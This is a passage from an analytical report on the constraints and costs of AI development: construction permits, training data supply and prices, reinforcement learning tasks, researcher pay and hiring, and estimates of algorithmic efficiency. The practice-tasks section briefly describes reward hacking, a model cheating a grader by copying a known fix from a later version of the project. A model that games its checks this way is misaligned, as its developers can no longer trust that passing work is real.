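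The industry cannot buy permission to build, but permission is not yet the main limit on American construction. Barkin's figures suggest a lack of it will hold back only a small part of the capacity due in 2027. That could change if Texas renews its pause or more states follow New York, because developers would have fewer places to build. The permitting reforms governments could make are covered later in this report.

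A company can reduce its own risk by applying in several counties at once and dropping the sites that meet resistance. This costs little compared with the chips, but speculative applications can alarm communities where no developer seriously intends to build. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it adopted a six-month moratorium in August, though developers had approached neighboring communities.

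## Training data

A developer with chips, power and a finished building still needs something to train its models on. It can draw on six kinds of data, and each has its own suppliers:

| Kind | What it contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human text | Web pages, code and books that people wrote for other reasons | Mostly the open web |
| Licensed archives | Similar material under copyright or behind a paywall | Publishers and large websites |
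| Expert work | Ideal answers and grading criteria written for AI training | Data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI |
| Practice tasks | Problems with an automatic grader, also called reinforcement learning environments | Startups, data companies and developers' own teams |
| Generated data | Text and solutions that an AI model produces | The developer's own chips |
| Records of real use | Logs of people working with software or AI assistants | App companies and developers' own products |

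### Forecasts that text would run out

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the stock of human writing with the growth of training datasets. They predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and that lower-quality text would last until at least 2030. In 2024 they revised the forecast, expecting developers to use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032. By then, researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and edited articles, and that models keep learning from text they have already seen.

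Epoch AI's scaling study of the same year gave a similar date. It estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, some 30 times the largest known training dataset. If training compute grew fourfold a year, runs following the Chinchilla rule would need all of this text in about five years. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, but it was unclear how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

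Developers have not run out of training data, partly because single training runs have grown more slowly than the trend. The formula in the first section implies that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least as much as most of the 2026 Claude models needed, requires about 18 trillion tokens, or less than 4% of the indexed web.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because most web text is low quality. Filtering for FineWeb, a public training dataset, removed about 85% of the original tokens. Filtering the indexed web as strictly would leave 75 trillion tokens. If training runs began growing fourfold a year again, the text they need would double each year and pass that amount in a little over two years. Some developers are probably already closer to the limit, because they train small models on far more text than the rule requires, which makes the models cheaper to run.

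The forecasts may have been roughly right about the supply of text, but models kept improving because developers found better methods and moved compute into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks rather than more web pages. A bigger budget for web text now mostly buys better filtering. Epoch AI projects that the web will grow by only about 50% between 2024 and 2030, and no AI company can speed that up much.

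### What copyright adds to the price

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this rule to AI training on books. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use, and that the company could scan printed books it bought but could not build a library from pirated copies. The other ruled for Meta but warned that copying books for training without permission would often be illegal, because AI-written books can take sales from the authors.

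Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The company spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Buying the books at $30 each would have cost about $15 million, a hundredth as much, so the settlement made piracy expensive without making books hard to get.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a legal search tool on summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a rival database. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether training generative AI is fair use remains unresolved, as do the suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The ruling helps owners of specialized archives,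 who can now ask for more money from a company that wants to train a direct competitor.

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright would not greatly reduce the total amount of text available for training, because bloggers can rarely prove that a company used their posts, let alone afford a lawsuit. It expected a larger effect on books and news, which are among the best sources. Large publishers can sue, but they can also license their material, as Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. Several developers can train on the same archive. But once a developer has licensed the good archives, doubling its budget only raises the price of text that already exists.

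### Expert work

Developers pay for new material where the web has too little. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a former content marketer who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her work. She and several hundred others spent hours on each task, making up questions a user might ask, writing ideal answers, and listing in detail what made each answer good.

Pay depends on the field. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while the research firm Sacra puts average pay at Mercor at just over $85 an hour.

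Mercor's accounts are the best public evidence of how fast this market is growing. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). About two-thirds of the revenue goes to the experts.

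These sums are small compared with the cost of compute. OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Mercor's June rate from all its customers is about 6% of that.

Supply has responded quickly to this money. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, a tiny fraction of the world's lawyers, doctors and engineers, so it can still recruit many more. However, some of the revenue growth may come from higher pay or fees rather than more work.

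Doubling the amount of useful training data is harder than doubling the amount purchased. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 reported in November that AI developers had begun training models with and without each purchased dataset to measure what it added, and had blacklisted some suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) also describes rumors that some suppliers use experts' names to vouch for machine-generated data. A buyer that doubles its order without doubling its checks may therefore get little more usable data.

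Chinese developers buy expert data in the United States too. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes figure in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). American export rules restrict the chips these companies can buy but have evidently left much of the data trade open.

### Practice tasks

A practice task consists of an instruction, a place to carry it out and a grader. The developer might give the model a copy of a software project with a known bug, let it edit the code, and then run the project's tests to see whether the bug is gone. For office work, the model might use an imitation of a travel website or a spreadsheet program.

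Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell reinforcement learning tasks. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but a very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs about $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would be a one-time cost of about $6 million.

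Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on practice tasks and their environments over the next year. The investor Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic's actual contracts with coding and computer-use vendors were worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected AI developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even with that growth, Anthropic would spend well under $1 billion, though the estimate excludes tasks that the company builds itself.

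At $200 to $2,000 each, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Using them costs more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why, with prices for xAI's model Grok 4:

- One attempt at a hard task produces about 100,000 tokens, worth $1.50 at $15 per million.
- If the model makes 64 attempts and the developer uses the task in five rounds of training, the cost is 64 × 5 × $1.50, or $480.
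- Attempts were getting about five times longer each year, which would bring the cost to $2,400 a task.

At $2,400 of compute per task, the 500,000 expensive tasks would need $1.2 billion and the 5 million cheap ones $12 billion. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it gains from this argument. The calculation values compute at the retail price, which is too high for a developer that could not have sold the same capacity to customers. But even at a fifth of that price, a buyer of cheap tasks would spend more on compute than on the tasks, and a bad task wastes that compute.

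A good task is hard to make because the model learns by comparing its own attempts, and it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Buyers usually want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start and may drop a task once the rate reaches around 70%, so developers need a steady supply of harder tasks. The grader must also resist cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may copy the real fix from a later version of the project.

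One seller told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck". Buyers and sellers said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise, and that some contractors may hand the work to a chatbot. Another seller said that only this difficulty limited its revenue. Paying more for each task may therefore help more than ordering twice as many.

### Records of real use

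Some app companies now sell logs of how people use their products. 虎嗅 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for one that captures a whole piece of work. A friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app, who had asked where AI was heading, to give up the product and sell data.

AI developers with many users collect such records themselves, as does Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models. Collecting records from another company's software requires that company's cooperation. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe, but Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site. Doubling the budget brings more records from companies that are willing to sell, but the supply grows only as fast as people use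 the software, and those companies' customers may object. Privacy is a risk for all these suppliers. Mercor lost four terabytes of data in a breach and faces a class action, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

### Turning compute into data

A developer can also have an existing model write training data for the next one. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of doing this for a new model trained with ten times as much compute as the old one. The old model would answer step by step, which takes ten times as much computation but gives answers about as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute.

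The formula from the first section shows the cost. Suppose the old model has N parameters and learned from D tokens, at a cost of 6 × N × D. Ten times the compute allows 3.16 times more parameters and 3.16 times more tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes:

- Training the new model: 6 × 3.16N × 3.16D, or about 60ND
- Writing its data: 2N × 10 × 3.16D, or about 63ND

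Generating the synthetic data would take as much compute as the training, so total compute would double. Epoch AI called this estimate speculative because nobody had yet shown that the method works for pretraining a leading model. The world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), so one doubling equals about seven months of growth.

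Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think a developer can avoid this by using compute to improve each answer before training on it (*From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind). DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by searching many moves ahead and training on the moves the search favored.

Using a model to generate training data works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A computer can run tests on code, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. A developer can then let a model make thousands of attempts, keep the correct ones and train on them, so having more chips lets the developer produce more data.

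In other fields, such as financial analysis and advertising, no program can test whether the work is good, so AI companies have paid experts billions of dollars to write grading criteria. The model then learns to satisfy these criteria, which may miss what a client cares about.

Another problem in medicine, long projects and physical experiments is that the true result takes time. In Mechanize's example, a model makes 320 attempts at each task. A developer can run 320 attempts at a bug fix in parallel and have the results the same day. Doing the same for a treatment that takes a year to show an effect would require hundreds of similar patients, permission to experiment on them, and a year. A developer also cannot repeat a three-month product launch 320 times with the same customers. An accurate simulation would help, but building one requires much of the missing knowledge.

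### Does progress follow the checkable fields?

Recent results mostly fit this account. Genewein and colleagues list some of the most impressive results AI systems have achieved using a lot of computing power. These include proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A computer can check much of this work. The only medical item on the list is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and people still have to test its proposals in a laboratory.

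These examples were chosen to show what cheap computing might bring, not to compare fields, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also has other explanations. Code is plentiful online and coding tools sell well, so AI developers would have invested heavily in programming even if code were harder to check.

More than a year ago, when people in the industry worried that chatbots were reaching a plateau, software was the exception, even though chatbots had by then been trained for years on human ratings in every field. That favors checking as an explanation for the progress in software. But the checks need not be very good. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, after it found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it re-examined. Models still improved quickly at programming, so rough checks in other fields may help more than the strict version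 of the argument implies.

How much skill carries over from one field to another also matters. One seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than hoped. If that is generally true, a developer cannot make up for the shortage in medicine by buying more mathematics tasks.

### Will data hold AI back?

Cunningham and colleagues cite some economists and AI researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to limit what models can do. They cite others who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods let a model learn as much from less text. If the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency reduced parameters and text by the same factor, a model would need about 2.4 times less text each year to reach the same ability.

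The evidence so far favors the second side on ordinary text. OpenAI's prediction error in pretraining has been falling faster since early 2026, although the stock of human text has hardly changed.

The first side has a stronger case on expert judgment. Better methods can get more out of a grading standard but cannot supply one that is missing. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and describe it as unsolved. They say that as models improve, developers need many more reliable ways to grade them, including on work the models do better than any human expert. A lawyer paid $400 an hour can write criteria for grading an ordinary contract, but it is less clear who could write them for a legal strategy better than any lawyer's.

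Both views can therefore be true, in different fields. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI progress accelerates on tasks that are easy to verify, including improving AI's own algorithms, while broader abilities lag for lack of data. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it. In that case, a shortage of data would slow AI research only a little but would delay AI's usefulness in hospitals much more.

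### Verdicts for data

| Kind of data | Would twice the money bring twice the useful amount? | One firm | The industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human text | No, it mostly buys better filtering | Buyable now | Not for sale |
| Licensed archives | Only until the firm has licensed the good ones | Buyable now | Not for sale beyond what publishers already hold |
| Expert work | Partly, if quality control keeps up | Buyable now | Buyable now |
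| Practice tasks a computer can check | Mostly, if the compute to use them doubles too | Buyable now | Buyable now |
| Practice tasks that need expert criteria | Less than twice | Buyable now, in part | Buyable now, in part |
| Generated data in checkable fields | Yes, if the money buys compute | Buyable now | Same as chips |
| Records of real use | Only while willing sellers remain | Buyable now, in part | Grows with use of the software |
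| Results of slow work, such as medical trials | No | Not for sale, except for past results | Not for sale |

Money can buy generated data to the extent that it can buy chips, because producing the data mainly takes compute. A developer short of chips can solve a data shortage this way only by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

The last row describes the hardest limit. A company can pay to run more trials at once and can buy the records of old ones, but a trial that starts today and follows patients for five years will not have final results until 2031.

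## Human researchers

AI developers can recruit thousands of lawyers and programmers to write training data, but few people have led the training of a large model. Companies that say they are short of AI talent usually mean people with this experience.

### What the scarce people know

Engineers who work with AI are fairly common. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) counted about 1.2 million people with AI-related keywords in their job titles or descriptions in US workforce records for 2010 to 2023. People who can direct a large pretraining run are much rarer. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* put the number in China at about 200. A ByteDance recruiter said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to approach had a few hundred names.

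Researchers call the knowledge needed to train a large model a "recipe". It covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, what order to train in, and many small tricks that keep a run from failing. People learn it through trial and error on clusters of around 10,000 chips, which only a few companies own, and much of it is never published.

The recipe matters because mistakes are expensive. According to Wallstreetcn, one full experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). A researcher with good judgment, which people in the field call taste, can tell in advance which experiments are likely to fail. Suppose one in ten of a team's experiments finds an improvement, and a better researcher raises that to one in five. The team then finds as many improvements with half the chips.

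### How much a few people contribute

The evidence that a few people account for most AI progress is suggestive but weak. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces careers across the leading developers and finds that a small, dense network of people founded, staffed and led nearly all of them. Most of the links run through OpenAI and, before that, Google Brain. But few organizations were training large models at the time, so founders of new AI companies were likely to come from one of them anyway. Tracing the careers of well-known people also can't show how much their colleagues contributed.

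Hiring a single researcher sometimes has a visible effect. Zhou Chang, who had run multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in late 2024, and Wallstreetcn credits him with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's video model Seedance. ByteDance also had a very large budget and a big research team, so he can't have been the only cause.

High pay is an imperfect measure of how much a researcher contributes. 虎嗅 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the same person, so a researcher who earns ten times as much doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much. Headhunters supply many of the pay figures, and they earn more when companies believe talent is rare. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role, which would help outsiders measure researchers' contribution more accurately.

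### The price of a researcher

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the figure was total pay for some new hires (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). Fortune (2025) put the largest packages at $300 million over four years and reported a $200 million deal for Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple. By comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

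Such pay is small compared with the cost of compute. A $300 million package comes to $75 million a year, or 0.15% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. At that level of spending, a researcher who makes the chips 0.2% more productive is worth the money. 虎嗅 reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called the offers cheap compared with the value that companies create.

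Companies also hire groups of people through corporate deals. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff. The investment also bought a large stake in the company, so the figure overstates the cost of hiring them. Meta agreed to buy the venture capital firm NFDG before hiring its two founders, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In some deals, a company hires a startup's leaders without buying the startup, and 虎嗅 warns that the remaining employees' stock options may become worthless.

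Pay has risen for researchers well below the top. One algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company told Wallstreetcn that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. The best-paid specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), and a handful may earn far more.

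虎嗅 expects researchers' pay to fall if the big cloud companies run short of cash, and thinks the premium goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the time. A researcher whose specialty stopped being the bottleneck would lose much of that premium, even if their ability hadn't changed.

### How fast the companies are growing

Total staff at leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Palazzolo of The Information reports that Anthropic had about 300 employees in December 2023 and about 3,000 in May 2026, which works out to 2.6-fold growth a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports slower growth at Google DeepMind, about 1.4-fold a year.

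Many of the new employees are not researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, more than any other category. Anthropic's research staff may still be growing about as fast as the rest of the company. Huxiu cites data from People in AI showing that the number of researchers there grew by about 150% in a year.

The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. Growth explains this without high turnover, because if a group grows 2.5-fold in a year, at least 60% of its members have been there less than a year. The company's experienced researchers therefore have a lot of people to train.

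### One company's gain is usually another's loss

OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind, and The Decoder reported that Meta then hired them in 2025. Beyer denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. These moves changed which company employed them but did not increase the number of researchers in the world.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, ChinaTechNews reports. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to the People in AI data that 虎嗅 cites. That left it with seven fewer, though the people it gained may have been better than those it lost.

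AI lab employees don't always change jobs for money. *AI Labs*, a 2025 analysis of staff retention, found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, against 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

But moves between companies also spread knowledge, because researchers take what they know with them and their former colleagues still know it. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier studies in which companies gained technical know-how by hiring engineers from better-informed rivals. Wallstreetcn describes some candidates revealing their team's methods in job interviews. This helps weaker companies catch up but does much less for the leading company, which already knows the methods.

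Countries compete for the same people. Between 2022 and 2025, China's share of the world's top AI researchers grew from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to a Carnegie China study summarized in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Immigration rules affect these shares, but they don't indicate whether the world has more top researchers than before.

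Training a new researcher takes years. A doctorate usually takes four to six, and a graduate then needs to work on several large projects before leading one. Developers are trying to start this training earlier. Doctoral interns in core areas at the biggest Chinese companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan ($700 to $830) a day, about half of what such interns typically earned in a month two years ago. Higher pay should attract more students, but it can't increase the number of large training runs available for them to learn on.

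### Why twice the people do less than twice the work

Suppose a team has 20 promising ideas to test. Each researcher could run one experiment a month but spends 1% of the month talking to each colleague. Nobody assigns the ideas, so each experiment tests one of the 20 at random.

| | 10 researchers | 20 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time left for experiments | 91% | 81% |
| Experiments a month | 9.1 | 16.2 |
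| Different ideas tested | about 7.5 | about 11.3 |

With n experiments, the expected number of different ideas tested is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), because each experiment has a 5% chance of picking any given idea. Doubling the team raises that number by about 50%.

Economists often model this loss by treating research output as proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, nothing is lost. In this example λ is about 0.6, since 2 to the power 0.6 is about 1.5. The real value for AI research is uncertain.

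A manager could prevent the repeats by giving each idea to one person, and the larger team could then test 16 ideas, though assigning the work takes time too. Rival companies can't divide up ideas this way because they keep their results secret, so the industry as a whole probably loses more to repetition than any single company does.

Extra researchers also have to share the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, this implies that 1% more researchers would raise total research effort by about a third of 1%. Doubling the number of researchers with the same chips would raise it by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Duplicated work would reduce the gain further. The estimate dates from 2024, and spending on chips has grown very quickly since, so the share may now be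 lower.

### What Meta got for its money

Meta's hiring spree followed the poor reception of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The results look disappointing at first sight. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) scores Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. The leader in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

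That comparison overstates the gap, because Muse Wonder isn't Meta's best model. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 when Meta released both models in October, according to Chen (2026), *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Fable 5.2 came out a few weeks later.

Scores from different months aren't reliable guides to progress either. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now lists it at 37. The scale must have changed, because the model can hardly have become that much worse. Rankings are a safer guide. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, ranked fourth in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), and version 1.3 ranked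 third in September.

So Meta went from a disappointing release to near the front in about nine months after its hiring spree, but it didn't take the lead. Three other things make it hard to say how much of this the new researchers caused:

- **Compute.** Meta gave its new lab more chips at the same time, so the hires can't take all the credit for the recovery. Epoch AI estimates that the lab still probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, partly because Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements. That may have kept it from the lead.
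- **Strategy.** *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the company as a low-cost competitor. A company that wants cheap models may accept lower scores.
- **Time.** The new team had been working together for little more than a year, so its best work may be still to come.

The case is good evidence that a rich company can become competitive again by spending heavily. It is weaker evidence about whether money can buy the lead, because only one company has tried this on such a scale and its rivals were also improving.

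### Why xAI rented out its chips

xAI seems to show the opposite problem. It built Colossus 1 faster than its rivals thought possible to plan for, then leased it to Anthropic. The lease runs through May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relays CNBC's reading of the prospectus that SpaceX, xAI's owner, filed before selling shares. Over three years the rent would come to about $45 billion.

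Colossus 1 held nearly half of the 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates xAI was using at the end of 2025. A company with more good experiments than it could run would be unlikely to give up that much computing power. The lease therefore fits the idea that xAI could buy chips faster than it could find people to use them well.

Several other explanations fit at least as well. xAI may have had too few paying customers to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, in which case renting out the chips could be more profitable than using them. SpaceX was about to go public, and a large contract would have appealed to investors. xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could give up the older site and still have more compute than before.

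xAI's models also remained competitive. Its Grok 4.6 scored 61 in September, level with versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A serious shortage of good researchers would probably have shown up there. The lease is better evidence that xAI lacked customers than that it lacked talent, though it does show that a company can have more chips than it can use profitably.

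### Verdicts for researchers

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can lead large runs, one firm | Buyable now, by outbidding rivals | Buyable now | Buyable now |
| People who can lead large runs, the industry | Reallocated, not expanded | Buyable after a wait, in part | Buyable after a wait |
| Other AI engineers, one firm | Buyable now | Buyable now | Buyable now |
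| Other AI engineers, the industry | Buyable now, in part, by retraining other programmers | Buyable now | Buyable now |

The first row applies only to companies that can offer plenty of chips as well as high pay, because researchers need chips to do their work. A company that hires a famous team but can't give it enough compute will get much less from the team.

The industry's wait for more researchers who can lead large training runs depends partly on chips. Someone who has never worked on a large run can't learn to lead one from papers, so developers have to give less experienced people real responsibility for expensive experiments that use many chips. Bigger hiring budgets won't speed this up if every company spends them on people who already have that experience. The wait could also shorten if AI systems take over some of the research.

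## Algorithmic ideas

Companies compete for experienced researchers largely because those researchers find ways to train better models on the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Other estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold, and how much spending can increase the gain depends partly on what these figures measure.

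### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from released models. For each model they need an estimate of its training compute, a score for its ability and its release date. The simplest method is to pick one level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, warns that these trends often rest on a handful of models. Some trends imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold in a year.

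*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a statistical model instead. It puts 179 AI models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that

C = k × ln F + b

Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much a model's ability rises with training compute, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. Better methods and data raised the ability of leading models by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same yearly improvement from compute alone would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute.

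A small change in k changes the answer a lot. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. The 2026 Epoch AI essay gives a best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about how quickly the cheapest model that matches an existing ability gets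 cheaper.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training as a whole | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of leading models | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that another model already has | About 60-fold |

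The higher figures count more kinds of improvement. Reinforcement learning has raised benchmark scores quickly, but estimates for pretraining alone leave it out. MIRI's figure also includes gains available only to developers behind the frontier, who can train on a stronger model's output.

Better data also explains part of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design alone could achieve this, and cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of the improvement comes from filtered, targeted and machine-written training text. If Millidge is right, money can buy much of what people call algorithmic progress in the same way, and with the same limits, as it buys data.

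Similar estimates can also be based on different measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's threefold figure alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another threefold figure based on the falling price of openly available models. The price of using a model and the compute needed to train one can fall at different rates.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

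Ho and colleagues' estimate adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small language models, removed modern components, and measured how much more compute the weakened models needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, the group could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

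The transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. It was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and, by the group's extrapolation, 352-fold for an early transformer at 2023 budgets. The Chinchilla rule added 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. Together they make roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. By this account, two inventions produced most of the progress, and developers realized the gains by building larger models.

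This would matter a great deal for the rest of the forecast, because a shortage of chips or power would then slow algorithmic progress as well. But the 2023 figure extrapolates to runs at least 10,000 times larger than any in the experiments, which also left out data selection and reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their data on published models and found it negligible. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale that is now tiny. Faster code, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations, may explain part of that drop.

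Companies may overstate their algorithmic progress if they measure it only at the larger scale of a new model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks companies measure often enough to keep this error small, but they have not published the data needed to check this.

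### What drove recent gains

According to Ho's summary of the 2024 study, algorithms mattered less than growth in compute over the previous decade. By contrast, Kaplan writes in Anthropic's account of recent years that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's training runs used.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed within 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about five times what GPT-4 took in 2023, or growth of about 1.6-fold a year over three and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year over the same period, it accounts for about 80% of the growth in effective compute (ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 1.6)). The comparison is between different companies' models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, notes that Fable and Mythos may have used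 more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

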